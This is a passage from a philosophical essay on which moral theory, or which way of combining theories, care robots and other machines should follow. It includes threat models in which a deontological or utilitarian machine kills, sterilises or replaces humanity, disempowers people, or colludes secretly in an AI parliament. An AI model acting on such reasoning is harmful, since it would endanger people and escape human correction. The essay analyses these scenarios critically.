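Della Foresta opposes designs that use consequentialism in a crisis and Kantian rules the rest of the time, because they add complexity and make the machine less predictable. He finds a purely Kantian machine promising but rejects it because it cannot rank two maxims that conflict. A program that meets such a conflict might stop. Stopping may be acceptable if a nurse is nearby to take over, but not on a motorway.

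Deontologists can repair this fault. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a machine that learns moral rules and can rank them by priority, which settles what it does when two obligations conflict. Consequentialism gives a single verdict only after designers have decided what well-being is, whose well-being counts and how to treat risk. Two companies that made these decisions differently could build consequentialist cars that failed to cooperate. The motorway example therefore supports a shared standard more than consequentialism, because two cars that followed the same detailed emergency code would coordinate just as well.

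Della Foresta cites Jeremy, an early program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, as evidence that a machine can do the calculation. Jeremy, which they described in 2005, computed the right act under hedonistic act utilitarianism. For each possible act, the user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel and how likely this was. Jeremy multiplied the two figures for each person, added up the results and recommended the act with the highest total.

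Suppose feelings are scored from −2 to 2, and the truth has an 80 per cent chance of distressing the patient severely (−2) and a 50 per cent chance of bringing her daughter mild relief (1). Telling the truth then scores 0.8 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −1.1. A lie with an 80 per cent chance of pleasing the patient mildly (1) scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so Jeremy recommends the lie. This arithmetic is easy, but the user must first predict how everyone will feel and rate those feelings on a common scale, which is the hard part.

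Critics object that a machine without such a user would have to be almost omniscient. Della Foresta replies that humans can be consistent consequentialists without being omniscient. A machine could use shortcuts, such as focusing on its immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects. But he defines consequentialism as impartial, and a machine that gives people little weight merely because they are far away is not impartial. It might still come closer to the theory's aims than a machine that tried to calculate everything.

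### Oesterheld's case for preference utilitarianism

Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, also favours consequentialism for machines but rejects maximising pleasure. He doubts that anyone can define pleasure for every kind of agent without referring to what the agent wants. He therefore recommends preference utilitarianism, under which the machine should satisfy the preferences of everyone concerned as far as possible.

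Oesterheld argues, in part, that deontology is hard to define precisely. Deontologists commonly distinguish between causing a death and allowing one, and between intended and foreseen results. He thinks these distinctions reflect human habits of thought that a machine may not share. He points out that even deontologists don't object to lifting an arm and bending a finger unless the hand holds a gun pointed at somebody. He also argues that people affected by a powerful machine care about what happens to them and not about the machine's good will, just as nobody asks whether a thunderstorm has good intentions.

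He thinks preference utilitarianism can answer a common type of objection to moral theories. Critics often say that a machine strictly following a theory would do something nobody wants, such as killing one patient for organs or forcing everyone into a perfect but boring world. A machine that satisfies preferences would not do what nobody wants. If people prefer a robot that never lies, the theory may even require the robot to behave like a deontologist.

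The answer works less well when people disagree. If most of the ward would rather not pay for one patient's expensive treatment, her preference has to outweigh all of theirs combined. Oesterheld's own version makes the counting harder, because he thinks that moral standing comes in degrees and that mice, bacteria and even inanimate objects have some. A human body carries tens of trillions of bacteria. If each bacterium's preferences counted for one trillionth of a person's, a robot about to give a patient antibiotics would have to weigh their opposing preferences as heavily as those of tens of people. Designers could choose a smaller fraction, but they would be relying on their own moral judgement to choose it.

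Oesterheld also notes that consequentialism seems to avoid Tonkens's question of whether a Kantian may build a Kantian machine. It does so only in part, because a consequentialist may find that a machine with fixed rules produces better results than a consequentialist one.

### Deontology as the safer choice

Many people would feel safer with a machine that has firm prohibitions. D'Alessandro sets out the case for deontology before criticising it. Deontology is probably the most popular type of moral theory among the general public, because most people are religious and the major religions teach largely deontological ethics. Logicians have also developed formal systems for reasoning about duties, which programmers could use as a starting point. Most importantly, many deontological theories have strong principles against doing harm, while standard consequentialism recommends dangerous acts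 whenever their expected value is high enough.

D’Alessandro argues that a machine can nevertheless be moral without being safe. He calls a machine safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people, and he focuses on extreme harms such as human extinction. A consequentialist machine that sacrifices test subjects for a greater benefit may follow its theory perfectly and still be unsafe. A machine can also be safe without being moral, such as an abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can use.

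He thinks designers should put safety first when the two aims conflict and the danger is great enough. Unlike extinction, a safety measure can usually be reversed, and people will never be certain that the machine's moral theory is correct. He also borrows Bernard Williams's thought experiment about wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without human beings. Williams thought people would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity.

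### From harm avoidance to human extinction

Moderate deontologists, who allow exceptions to duties when enough is at stake, hold that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons for benefiting. D'Alessandro shows how this view can lead to anti-natalism, the position that having children is wrong.

1. Having a child creates a person who will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
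3. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The expected benefits of life to the child are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore having a child is wrong.

The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad, but this version does not depend on that claim. Suppose a life contains 80 units of pleasure and 20 of pain, which most people would consider good. If harms count ten times as much as benefits, the pain weighs 10 × 20 = 200, which exceeds the 80 units of pleasure, so creating the person is wrong. But if harms count only twice as much, the pain weighs 40 and creating her is permissible.

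A machine that accepted the conclusion might only refuse to work in a fertility clinic. Deontological rules usually govern an agent's own actions and do not tell it to use any effective means to stop others from breaking the rules. D'Alessandro describes two ways the machine could still become dangerous.

The machine might try to prevent its own future wrongdoing, since it could expect people to use it, or a modified version of it, to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds. Some deontologists think an agent should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to keep itself from violating many more later. About 10¹⁰ people are alive today, while estimates of the possible future population run from 10²³ to 10³⁸. A machine that followed this principle might therefore kill or disable everyone now alive. A machine that refused to commit any wrong to prevent later ones might still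 count painless mass sterilisation as permissible.

It might also think the world is better when others follow the rules too, and promote this by means it considers innocent, such as persuasion. A very persuasive machine might need to convince only a small group of leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else.

Other kinds of deontology have their own dangers. Some philosophers deny that two deaths are worse than one, because nobody suffers both. One of their proposals is to choose which group to save by a lottery weighted by group size. If the choice were between losing half of humanity and losing all of it, this lottery would leave a one in three chance of extinction.

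Designers could try to fix this with an absolute ban on killing people, but almost every act has some tiny chance of causing a death, so a ban on all such acts would leave the machine unable to do anything. If they permit acts below a certain level of risk, they must choose that level and tell the machine how to rank its options when all of them exceed it. Making harms count only slightly more than benefits would block the argument against having children, but it would bring the theory closer to consequentialism.

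The argument has many steps, and deontologists can reject some of them. Many would reject the second, since a child with a good life can hardly complain that her parents harmed her by having her. Most would also say that sterilising people against their will is a grave wrong, whatever it prevents. A person who found that her theory recommended extinction would probably conclude that the theory was mistaken, but D'Alessandro's point is that designers cannot rely on a machine to do the same. His argument shows that deontology does not guarantee safety, but it does not show that deontology is more dangerous than its rivals. It also concerns very powerful systems, and a bedside robot has no means of sterilising a whole population.

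### Would a utilitarian machine replace humanity?

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) presents a more direct route to extinction, this time from total utilitarianism, which adds up the well-being of all sentient beings. The theory gives no special weight to humans, so if AI systems became sentient, their pleasures would count as much as anyone's. If they could also get more pleasure than people from the same resources, and existed in far greater numbers, giving them everything would maximise total well-being. Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary "utility monster" that turns resources into pleasure so efficiently that utilitarians would have to let it consume everything. On this argument, AI systems could become real utility monsters.

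The essay is mainly about utilitarians who work at AI companies. Its reasoning applies even more directly to a machine that maximises total well-being, because the machine would have no attachment to its own species to hold it back.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described a compromise in which such AI systems receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. AI Frontiers argues that this still shows what utilitarians prioritize, and that nobody can control the future precisely enough to guarantee the human share. If a democratic public voted to keep people in charge, utilitarians might be tempted to release AI systems that could take over, even at some risk of extinction.

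A strict utilitarian would reject the compromise even if it reduced total well-being only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 units of resources, and that each unit produces 10 units of well-being if people have it and 100 if AI systems have it. Giving everything to the AI systems yields 1,000,000. Leaving one unit for people yields 999,900 + 10 = 999,910, a loss of less than a hundredth of one per cent.

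Utilitarians can reply that nobody knows whether the AI systems would feel anything. D'Alessandro reports that Shulman and Bostrom want human beings to continue partly as a hedge against moral error. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI systems have no experiences.

| Choice | If AI systems are sentient (70%) | If they are not (30%) | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to AI systems | 1,000,000 | 0 | 700,000 |
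| One unit for people, who can never reclaim the rest | 999,910 | 10 | 699,940 |
| One unit for people, who reclaim everything if it was a mistake | 999,910 | 100,000 | 729,937 |

In this example, the human share is worthwhile because the survivors could discover and correct the mistake. Uncertainty alone would not save humanity. A utilitarian who reasons this way has a strong reason to keep people alive and able to take back control. The reply becomes weaker as people grow more confident that AI systems are sentient, and it fails if the AI systems would never give anything back.

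In an earlier essay, Oesterheld suggests a different reply, that a machine that satisfies preferences would not replace humanity with AI systems because hardly anyone wants that. This protects people while they are the main holders of preferences, but billions of new AI systems with strong preferences of their own could outweigh them. A utilitarian could prevent this by counting only beings who already exist or will exist whatever the machine does, so that creating happy AI systems is no improvement in itself. Average utilitarianism would not help, since replacing people with happier beings raises the average.

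### What a machine cannot calculate

So far the argument has assumed that a machine can work out what its theory requires. Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, asks whether any computer could. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size. They usually call a problem tractable if some method keeps that growth within a fixed power of the size, such as its square. If the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power whatever the method, the problem is intractable, and a faster computer makes little difference.

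Consequentialism faces this difficulty as soon as a machine can combine acts. The care robot might call the patient's daughter, give a sedative, or do both, and the sedative may spoil the benefit of the call. Since the value of a combination need not equal the sum of its acts' values, the robot must check every combination to be sure of finding the best one. With *n* possible acts there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, so each additional act roughly doubles the number to check.

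| Possible acts | Combinations | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | Far less than a second |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | About 1 second |
| 50 | About 10¹⁵ | About 13 days |
| 60 | About 10¹⁸ | About 37 years |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | About 40 trillion years |

These figures apply only to a robot that already knows the outcome of every combination, which no real robot does. They also don't count different orders of the same acts. If order matters, even four acts can make 64 different plans.

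Deontology looks much easier if somebody has already stored a suitable rule for every situation, because a machine can then look up the rule almost instantly. Stenseke also considers machines that must find good rules for themselves by asking what would happen if everyone followed them. Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the greatest total benefit is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no tractable method exists for NP-hard problems. If they are right, no tractable method can guarantee finding an equilibrium that even comes close to the best one.

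For virtue ethics, the difficulty is in learning. Stenseke's earlier design for virtuous machines uses a simple perceptron, which in effect draws a straight line between situations that call for an act and those that do not. Records of human conduct will contain some wrong labels, such as a reckless act marked as courageous. When some examples are mislabeled and each example has many features, finding the line that makes the fewest mistakes is also NP-hard.

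Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible under the field's standard assumptions. But the results describe worst cases. A robot with four options can easily compare 15 combinations, and he acknowledges that modern learning systems often do much better in practice than theory can explain.

Designers of more ambitious machines will have to settle for approximations, which makes it doubtful that the machines implement the theory. Under classic consequentialism, only the best available act is right, so a method that finds good plans but rarely the best one will nearly always choose acts that are wrong by that standard. Designers must also decide how large a shortfall to accept, with no guidance from the theory. The problem is more obvious with duties. A robot that deceives even one patient in a hundred breaks an absolute rule against deception, so such a rule cannot be approximately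 obeyed.

Approximation weakens the case for a single theory, even though a machine can reasonably be said to follow a theory it only approximates. Human utilitarians approximate too and still count as utilitarians, and D'Alessandro requires only that a moral machine can approximate its principles reasonably correctly and efficiently. But two robots with the same theory may make different decisions because one ignores effects after a week and the other ignores effects outside the hospital. When one of them does harm, an inspector may be unable to tell whether the theory or the shortcut is at fault.

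### Does this answer the plurality argument?

The fourth premise of the plurality argument is that designers have no good reason to select one theory when the theories conflict and nobody has shown which is correct. Defenders of a single theory can reject this premise. Designers need a standard that others can inspect and that treats similar cases alike, and this need is a good reason to select one theory even though it is not evidence that the theory is true.

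Consistency, ease of inspection and quick computation are reasons to have a single standard, but they don't show which standard is right. A rule that a robot must always obey the oldest person on the ward would meet all three. Safety doesn't settle the choice either, because both deontology and utilitarianism have versions that could endanger humanity if a powerful machine followed them. Designers therefore have to return to the arguments for the theories themselves, about which philosophers disagree.

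Designers may reasonably act on the theory they find best supported, as people do in other practical matters. In doing so, they accept the risk that the plurality argument identifies. If the theory is wrong, every copy of the robot will make the same mistakes. That may be tolerable for a care robot under close supervision, because consistent mistakes are easier to notice and the hospital can replace the program. It is much harder to accept for a system that people could not stop or correct.

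A patient who reasonably rejects the chosen theory also benefits, because she can read the standard that governs the robot and say exactly what she objects to. The designers can tell her they had to choose a theory, but that does not explain why she should have to live with their choice.

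## The case for combining several theories

Designers could reduce the risk of relying on a mistaken theory by giving the robot several theories and a rule for combining them. The robot would then act under moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are true, rather than about facts.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should handle uncertainty about morality in much the same way as uncertainty about facts. In a medical case they take from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug will completely cure the first condition but kill him if he has the second, and another drug will do the reverse. A third will almost completely cure either condition. The doctor should give him the third drug, even though she knows that one of the others would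 be better. In their simplest moral case, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but she isn't sure. She should order the risotto, because she would enjoy it just as much and would avoid doing wrong if animal welfare does have moral value.

In 2017 Kyle Bogosian applied this approach to machines. Bogosian argued that earlier projects had failed to deal with the disagreement among moral philosophers, and that designers should respond by making machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Someone who takes this view can accept that the theories conflict and that nobody has shown which is correct, and still deny that designers need to choose one.

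### Following the favourite theory

Suppose the care robot's designers have a credence of 0.5 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in Kantian ethics and 0.2 in virtue ethics. The patient has not asked whether she is dying. The robot can tell her now, withhold the news for good, or tell her later, when her family is there. She is frailer than in the earlier examples and would be more distressed by the news, so a utilitarian would prefer to withhold it. These invented scores show how choiceworthy each option is according to each theory. Choiceworthiness is MacAskill and colleagues' term for the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

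| Theory | Credence | Tell now | Withhold | Tell later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.3 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Under this rule, the robot follows utilitarianism and withholds the news, even though its designers give utilitarianism a 50% chance of being true and both other theories rank withholding last.

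MacAskill and colleagues object that this rule depends on how one counts theories. Utilitarians disagree about what well-being is, so suppose the designers split their credence in utilitarianism equally between a hedonist version and a desire version. Each version now has a credence of 0.25, so Kantian ethics, at 0.3, becomes the favourite and the robot tells the patient the news tonight. The designers have learned nothing about the patient or the merits of utilitarianism, and both versions may still favour withholding the news.

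Two defenders of the rule, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, answer that two theories count as one if you are certain you will never face a situation in which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this would divide most people's credence into tiny pieces. Their example is a woman with 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 98 per cent in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She isn't sure how much more they matter, so her 98 per cent is split among 98 slightly different theories at 1 per cent each. Under the rule she must follow utilitarianism, even though she is almost certain it is false.

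She could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right. This solves the counting problem, but it ignores how serious a mistake each option might be. In another of their cases, a doctor can give a drug to a person, give it to a chimpanzee, or split it between them. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that chimpanzees matter a great deal morally and a 50 per cent chance that they don't matter at all. Giving all of it to either patient is right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while splitting it is slightly wrong on both. Splitting the drug seems the most sensible choice, but this rule would never select it, because she is certain that it is wrong.

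### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend a rule that takes account of both credences and stakes. Where the theories' scores are comparable, one should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. For an option *A* and theories numbered 1 to *n*, this is

EC(*A*) = *p*₁ × *C*₁(*A*) + *p*₂ × *C*₂(*A*) + … + *p*ₙ × *C*ₙ(*A*)

where *p*ᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and *C*ᵢ(*A*) is the option's choiceworthiness according to that theory. In the ward, the results are:

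| Option | Calculation | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell now | 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 | 4.8 |
| Withhold | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 | 5.6 |
| Tell later | 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 | 7.6 |

The robot should tell her later. Only virtue ethics, the theory the designers have least confidence in, ranks this option first, but the other two theories rank it second.

The designers don't need exact credences to reach this result. If they keep their credences in Kantian ethics and virtue ethics in a ratio of 3 to 2, telling her later wins whenever their credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.06 and 0.75. A team that disagreed about whether that credence should be 0.35 or 0.6 could still agree on what the robot should do. They couldn't agree if they followed only their favourite theory, because at 0.6 the favourite is utilitarianism and the robot withholds the news,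 while at 0.35 the favourite is Kantian ethics, with a credence of 0.39, and the robot tells her now.

### Why the scores may not be comparable

The calculation assumes that a point means the same thing in every theory. Suppose we multiply all the Kantian scores by ten, to 100, 0 and 60. The Kantian ranking stays the same, and so do the relative sizes of the gaps between options. But expected choiceworthiness is now 31.8 for telling her now, 5.6 for withholding the news and 23.8 for telling her later, so the robot tells her now. Any multiplier above about 3.3 produces this switch, and neither Kantian ethics nor utilitarianism determines what the multiplier should be.

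MacAskill and colleagues distinguish two problems. The first is that some theories may only rank acts. A utilitarian can use gambles to measure the gaps between options. If saving one person for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving two, the step from saving nobody to saving one is as large as the step from saving one to saving two. Kant held that murder is worse than lying and that lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask which gap he thought was larger. If his theory gives only an order, the Kantian scores of 10, 6 and 0 show only which option comes first, second and third.

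The other problem arises even when each theory implies how much better one option is than another. A theory based on rights may forbid killing one person to save fifty, while utilitarianism requires it. There seems to be no way to compare how serious a mistake here would be under each theory. Some philosophers have thought this makes it impossible to combine theories. James Hudson concluded that a morally uncertain person could not hedge at all.

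One response is to impose a common scale on the theories. MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting for theories that measure the gaps between options but do not share a unit. This method rescales the scores so that every theory's scores have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. In the ward example, setting each theory's average to 0 and its variance to 1 gives weighted totals of about −0.45 for telling her now, −0.08 for withholding and 0.52 for telling her later. Multiplying the Kantian scores by ten beforehand does not change these totals.

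Rescaling exaggerates small differences if the robot does it separately for each decision. A utilitarian may think it barely matters whether the robot opens the curtains at seven or at eight, but rescaling would make this difference look as large as the difference between telling a patient the truth and lying to her. Designers can avoid this by rescaling over a wide range of decisions at once, but they must then choose which decisions to include, and that choice affects how much influence each theory gets.

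### Borda voting among theories

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues borrow a method from the study of voting. They treat each theory as a voter whose vote is weighted by the credence in that theory. Under the Borda rule, an option earns one point from a voter for every option the voter ranks below it. With three options, the first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0.

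| Option | Points from utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Tell now | 0, 2, 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Withhold | 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.0 |
| Tell later | 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |

The robot again tells her later. Multiplying the Kantian scores by ten changes nothing, because it leaves the rankings alone.

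The Borda rule ignores the size of the gaps between options, even when a theory specifies it. Under virtue ethics, telling her now scored only one point above withholding the news, and telling her later scored five points above telling her now, yet the Borda rule counts each step as one point.

MacAskill and colleagues also discuss the objection that the result depends on how one divides up the options. Suppose the robot's software adds a fourth option, to withhold the news and leave the patient's flowers unwatered. All three theories rank this just below withholding the news and watering the flowers. Withholding the news and watering the flowers now gets 3 points from utilitarianism and 1 from each of the others, or 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.0. Telling her later gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7. The robot will now withhold the news because of an added option that no theory ranks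 first. A person would probably never list the unwatered flowers as a separate option, but a planning program that generates thousands of possible acts easily might.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, points out that we cannot simply handle moral uncertainty with standard expected utility theory, because many moral theories deny that people should always maximise expected utility. He proposes a moral parliament instead. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to the credence we give it, and the delegates debate and vote.

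In the ward, the utilitarians would have 50 seats, the Kantians 30 and the virtue ethicists 20. If they voted on whether to withhold the news or tell her later, the result would be a tie, with the utilitarians for withholding it and everyone else for telling her later. But the utilitarians rate telling her later at 8 out of 10, so they would lose little by agreeing to it, and might do so in return for support on something that matters more to them, such as how the hospital shares out a scarce drug.

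Bargaining of this kind takes account of the stakes without a common scale, because each delegate compares options only by the standards of one theory. But each theory must provide a measure of how much better one option is than another. If Kantian ethics only ranks acts, a Kantian delegate cannot judge how much to concede on one question to win on another. Programmers would also need to specify who may propose a bargain, how long the debate lasts and what happens if the delegates can't agree.

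### A trial with Moral Machine data

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried Borda voting on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. In each dilemma, a car's brakes fail just before a pedestrian crossing, and the respondent decides whether it should stay in its lane or swerve, knowing that someone will die either way. They used the answers of 51,122 people who had completed all 13 dilemmas.

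They turned moral theories into six principles that a computer could check:

| Principle | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, including those of animals |
| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most remaining years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice its passengers rather than involve pedestrians |
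| Patient-centred deontology | Sacrifice its passengers or, if it can't, avoid swerving |
| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who are crossing legally |

For the third principle, they assumed that children were 10 years old, adults 35 and seniors 60, and that everyone would otherwise live to 85. One child therefore has 75 years left, and two seniors have 50 between them. The third principle favours the child, while the second favours the seniors.

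Kuilman and colleagues estimated a person's credence in a principle from the share of that person's choices that clearly fitted it. They formed parliaments of 100 delegates, some based on one respondent's credences and others on the average of all respondents' credences. The parliaments decided the dilemmas by majority vote, by Borda voting, or by letting the largest group of delegates decide. Under Borda voting, a delegate could give each option 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 used when the delegate's principle did not settle the case. The researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected or violated.

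Borda voting appeared to work well on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle. The researchers thought it would be misleading to discuss whether Borda was significantly better than the other methods. They saw how the principles were formulated as the larger problem. They had left out virtue ethics because it is hard to formalise, so people who think in its terms had no delegates. A system might also misapply a good principle, for instance by learning to treat everyone halfway across the road as crossing legally.

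The measure of success also favours methods that satisfy many principles at once, whether or not those principles are independent. Three of the six principles are versions of utilitarianism, and when a car can save five adults instead of one, doing so satisfies all three. Someone who cared only about the number of human lives would also appear to have some credence in the other two versions. The trial shows that the method runs on real data, but gives little evidence that it produces morally better decisions. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) describes a model that doesn't rely on philosophers' categories. It sorts people into a few classes with distinct moral preferences and uses these to represent a machine's moral uncertainty.

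### Storing several theories in one machine

A machine can also hold several theories without combining them. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, designed a standard file format for moral theories. It has three layers: a general template, a base theory such as Kantian ethics, and the version that a particular person or company holds. The file records whose welfare counts, whether consequences matter, and a list of principles that mark kinds of act or outcome as good or bad. Users may adjust some theories, for example by removing principles from utilitarianism, but they may not change Kant's.

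Rautenbach and Keet worked through three cases under four theories, including egoism (the view that one should serve one's own interests) and a Christian theory based on God's commands.

| Case | Utilitarianism | Egoism | Divine command | Kantian ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system can divert a train from five people towards one | Divert it | Divert it | Do not | Do not |
| An injured alcoholic, already drunk, asks her care robot for another drink | Refuse | Refuse | Either | Serve her |
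| A smart home detects a teenager smoking cannabis where it is illegal | Tell the police | Tell the parents | Tell the police | Tell the police |

The verdict that a Kantian robot must serve the drink depends on the claim that refusing would use the woman as a means to the robot's aim of healing her. Many Kantians would disagree. Declining to fetch a drink does not use anybody, and Kant thought that getting drunk violated a duty to oneself. Any method of combining theories would carry over a mistake like this one, however well it counted the votes.

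In this design the machine follows one theory at a time on behalf of its user. Rautenbach and Keet advise against making it easy to change theories, because people could then pick whichever one suited them at the moment. Their format marks principles only as good or bad, so it lacks the scores or rankings that a combined decision would need. They mention weights as a possible extension. Nallur describes another project, HERA, which represents several ethical principles at once as logical formulae. HERA depends on a human to describe in advance which acts cause which consequences.

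### A parliament of AI systems

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) proposes giving each outlook its own AI system. Dale and Saad worry that a powerful system might change its values after encountering a persuasive argument. Their main example is the argument that natural selection shaped people's values without tracking moral truth, so those values are unjustified. A system that found this convincing might stop caring about human life.

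One proposed remedy is a parliament of AI systems whose design, training or instructions make them reason differently, so an argument that misleads one is unlikely to mislead the others. Because the systems can act only when a large majority or all of them agree, most failures will be failures to act, which people can correct later.

Dale and Saad illustrate this with a parliament of three copies of GPT-4, which developers could train to respond as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a believer in common-sense morality. Testers would show the members made-up evidence that the human belief that early death is bad is unrelated to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person does not exist. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing. Dale and Saad describe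 this as a way to test the approach and report no results.

The protection depends on how independent the members are. If each of three members had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a killing, and their errors were unrelated, all three would approve it in only 0.1 per cent of cases. Three copies of the same model may share most of their errors, so the figure could be close to 10 per cent. Dale and Saad suggest that members might have to reason and vote separately, because debate could lead to groupthink or secret cooperation. Keeping them separate would also prevent the bargaining that makes Bostrom's parliament sensitive to stakes.

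Requiring unanimity also blocks good proposals. If each member approves a good proposal 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a parliament of three passes 73 per cent of good proposals and a parliament of ten passes only 35 per cent. Dale and Saad accept that the approach suits situations where waiting is safe, and that it is much less appealing in combat or on a motorway. It is also awkward in the ward, where failing to agree on whether to tell the patient amounts to withholding the news.

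### Impossibility theorems as a reason for uncertainty

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley uses mathematical proofs to reach a similar recommendation. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain sets of principles, even though each principle seems compelling. An example with invented numbers illustrates how such a conflict arises.

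| Population | Members | Total well-being | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| B | 1,000 people at 81 and 99,000 at 1 | 180,000 | 1.8 |
| C | 100,000 people at 2 | 200,000 | 2 |

B seems better than A, because the original people are better off and the additional people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has higher total and average welfare and no inequality. But A seems better than C, because everybody's life in C is barely worth living. These three judgements form a circle, so any complete ranking must reject at least one.

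Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of these rejections into a high-stakes system while people disagree about which to accept. He suggests leaving the machine uncertain, for example by letting it treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. He proves that it must then leave at least two comparisons in the circle open. It can't leave only one open, because if it were sure that B is better than A and that C is better than B, it would have to conclude that C is better than A.

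The other way is to give the machine probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that B is better than A. Eckersley proves a minimum level of uncertainty. Any complete ranking rejects at least one of the three judgements, so their probabilities of being rejected must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/3 or more. In a circle of *m* judgements, that minimum is 1/*m*. A machine could take the act most likely to be best if its probability exceeded the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person.

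In Eckersley's view, assigning weights to theories or having them vote in a parliament does not avoid the theorems. Suppose, for example, that designers calculate expected choiceworthiness with a credence of 0.99 in average utilitarianism and 0.01 in total utilitarianism, and treat a point of average well-being as equal to a point of total well-being. A population of 88,000 people, each with a well-being of 1, then scores 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 88,000, or about 881. A population of 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 80, scores 0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × 80,000, or about 879. The machine would choose the larger population, whose lives are barely tolerable, although its designers are 99 per cent sure that this is the wrong choice. Totals can grow without limit while averages cannot, so with a large enough population the less credible theory will always determine the choice.

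Eckersley argues that systems which divide doctors' time or money among patients already face the trade-offs in population theorems, and that similar conflicts probably arise between well-being, freedom and fairness. The theorems may therefore be relevant even to a bedside robot, which does not decide who will exist. Asking a person for help is of limited use, since people also find all three judgements in the circle compelling.

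He also conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain goals will not try to disempower people unless those people threaten a wide range of goals. This conjecture is much less secure than the theorems, because a machine that is unsure whether to promote pleasure or knowledge may still be sure that controlling more computers would help with both.

### Is the combining rule another contested choice?

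When the Kantian scores are ten times larger, the three rules recommend three different acts. The robot withholds the news if it follows the favourite theory, tells her now if it maximises expected choiceworthiness, and tells her later if it uses Borda voting. The choice of rule can therefore matter as much as the choice of theory, and philosophers disagree about the rules too. If designers need a rule for uncertainty about theories, they may also need a rule for uncertainty about rules, then another for uncertainty about those, and so on without end.

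MacAskill and colleagues reply that the regress need not be infinite. Even if people can doubt any particular level, it does not follow that anyone can doubt every level at once, and human minds are too limited to try. A person who is uncertain about moral theories, but not about how to deal with that uncertainty, can follow the rule they accept for dealing with it. They add that every account of rational choice must at some point apply to people who doubt it. Even the principle that you may deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit applies to people who reject it.

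This shows that designers can stop somewhere, but not that they have stopped in the right place. A team that had never thought about Borda voting would have no doubts about it, but that is a poor reason to use expected choiceworthiness. A machine could also represent far more levels of uncertainty than a person can, so its designers would have to decide where it should stop.

The regress is not a good reason to return to a single theory, because designers who choose utilitarianism alone have also chosen a way to handle their doubts about it, namely ignoring them. An advantage of combining theories is that different rules for combining them often agree. With the original scores, for example, expected choiceworthiness, variance voting and Borda voting all recommend telling the patient later. Designers could let the robot act when several reasonable rules agree and have it call a nurse when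 they don't.

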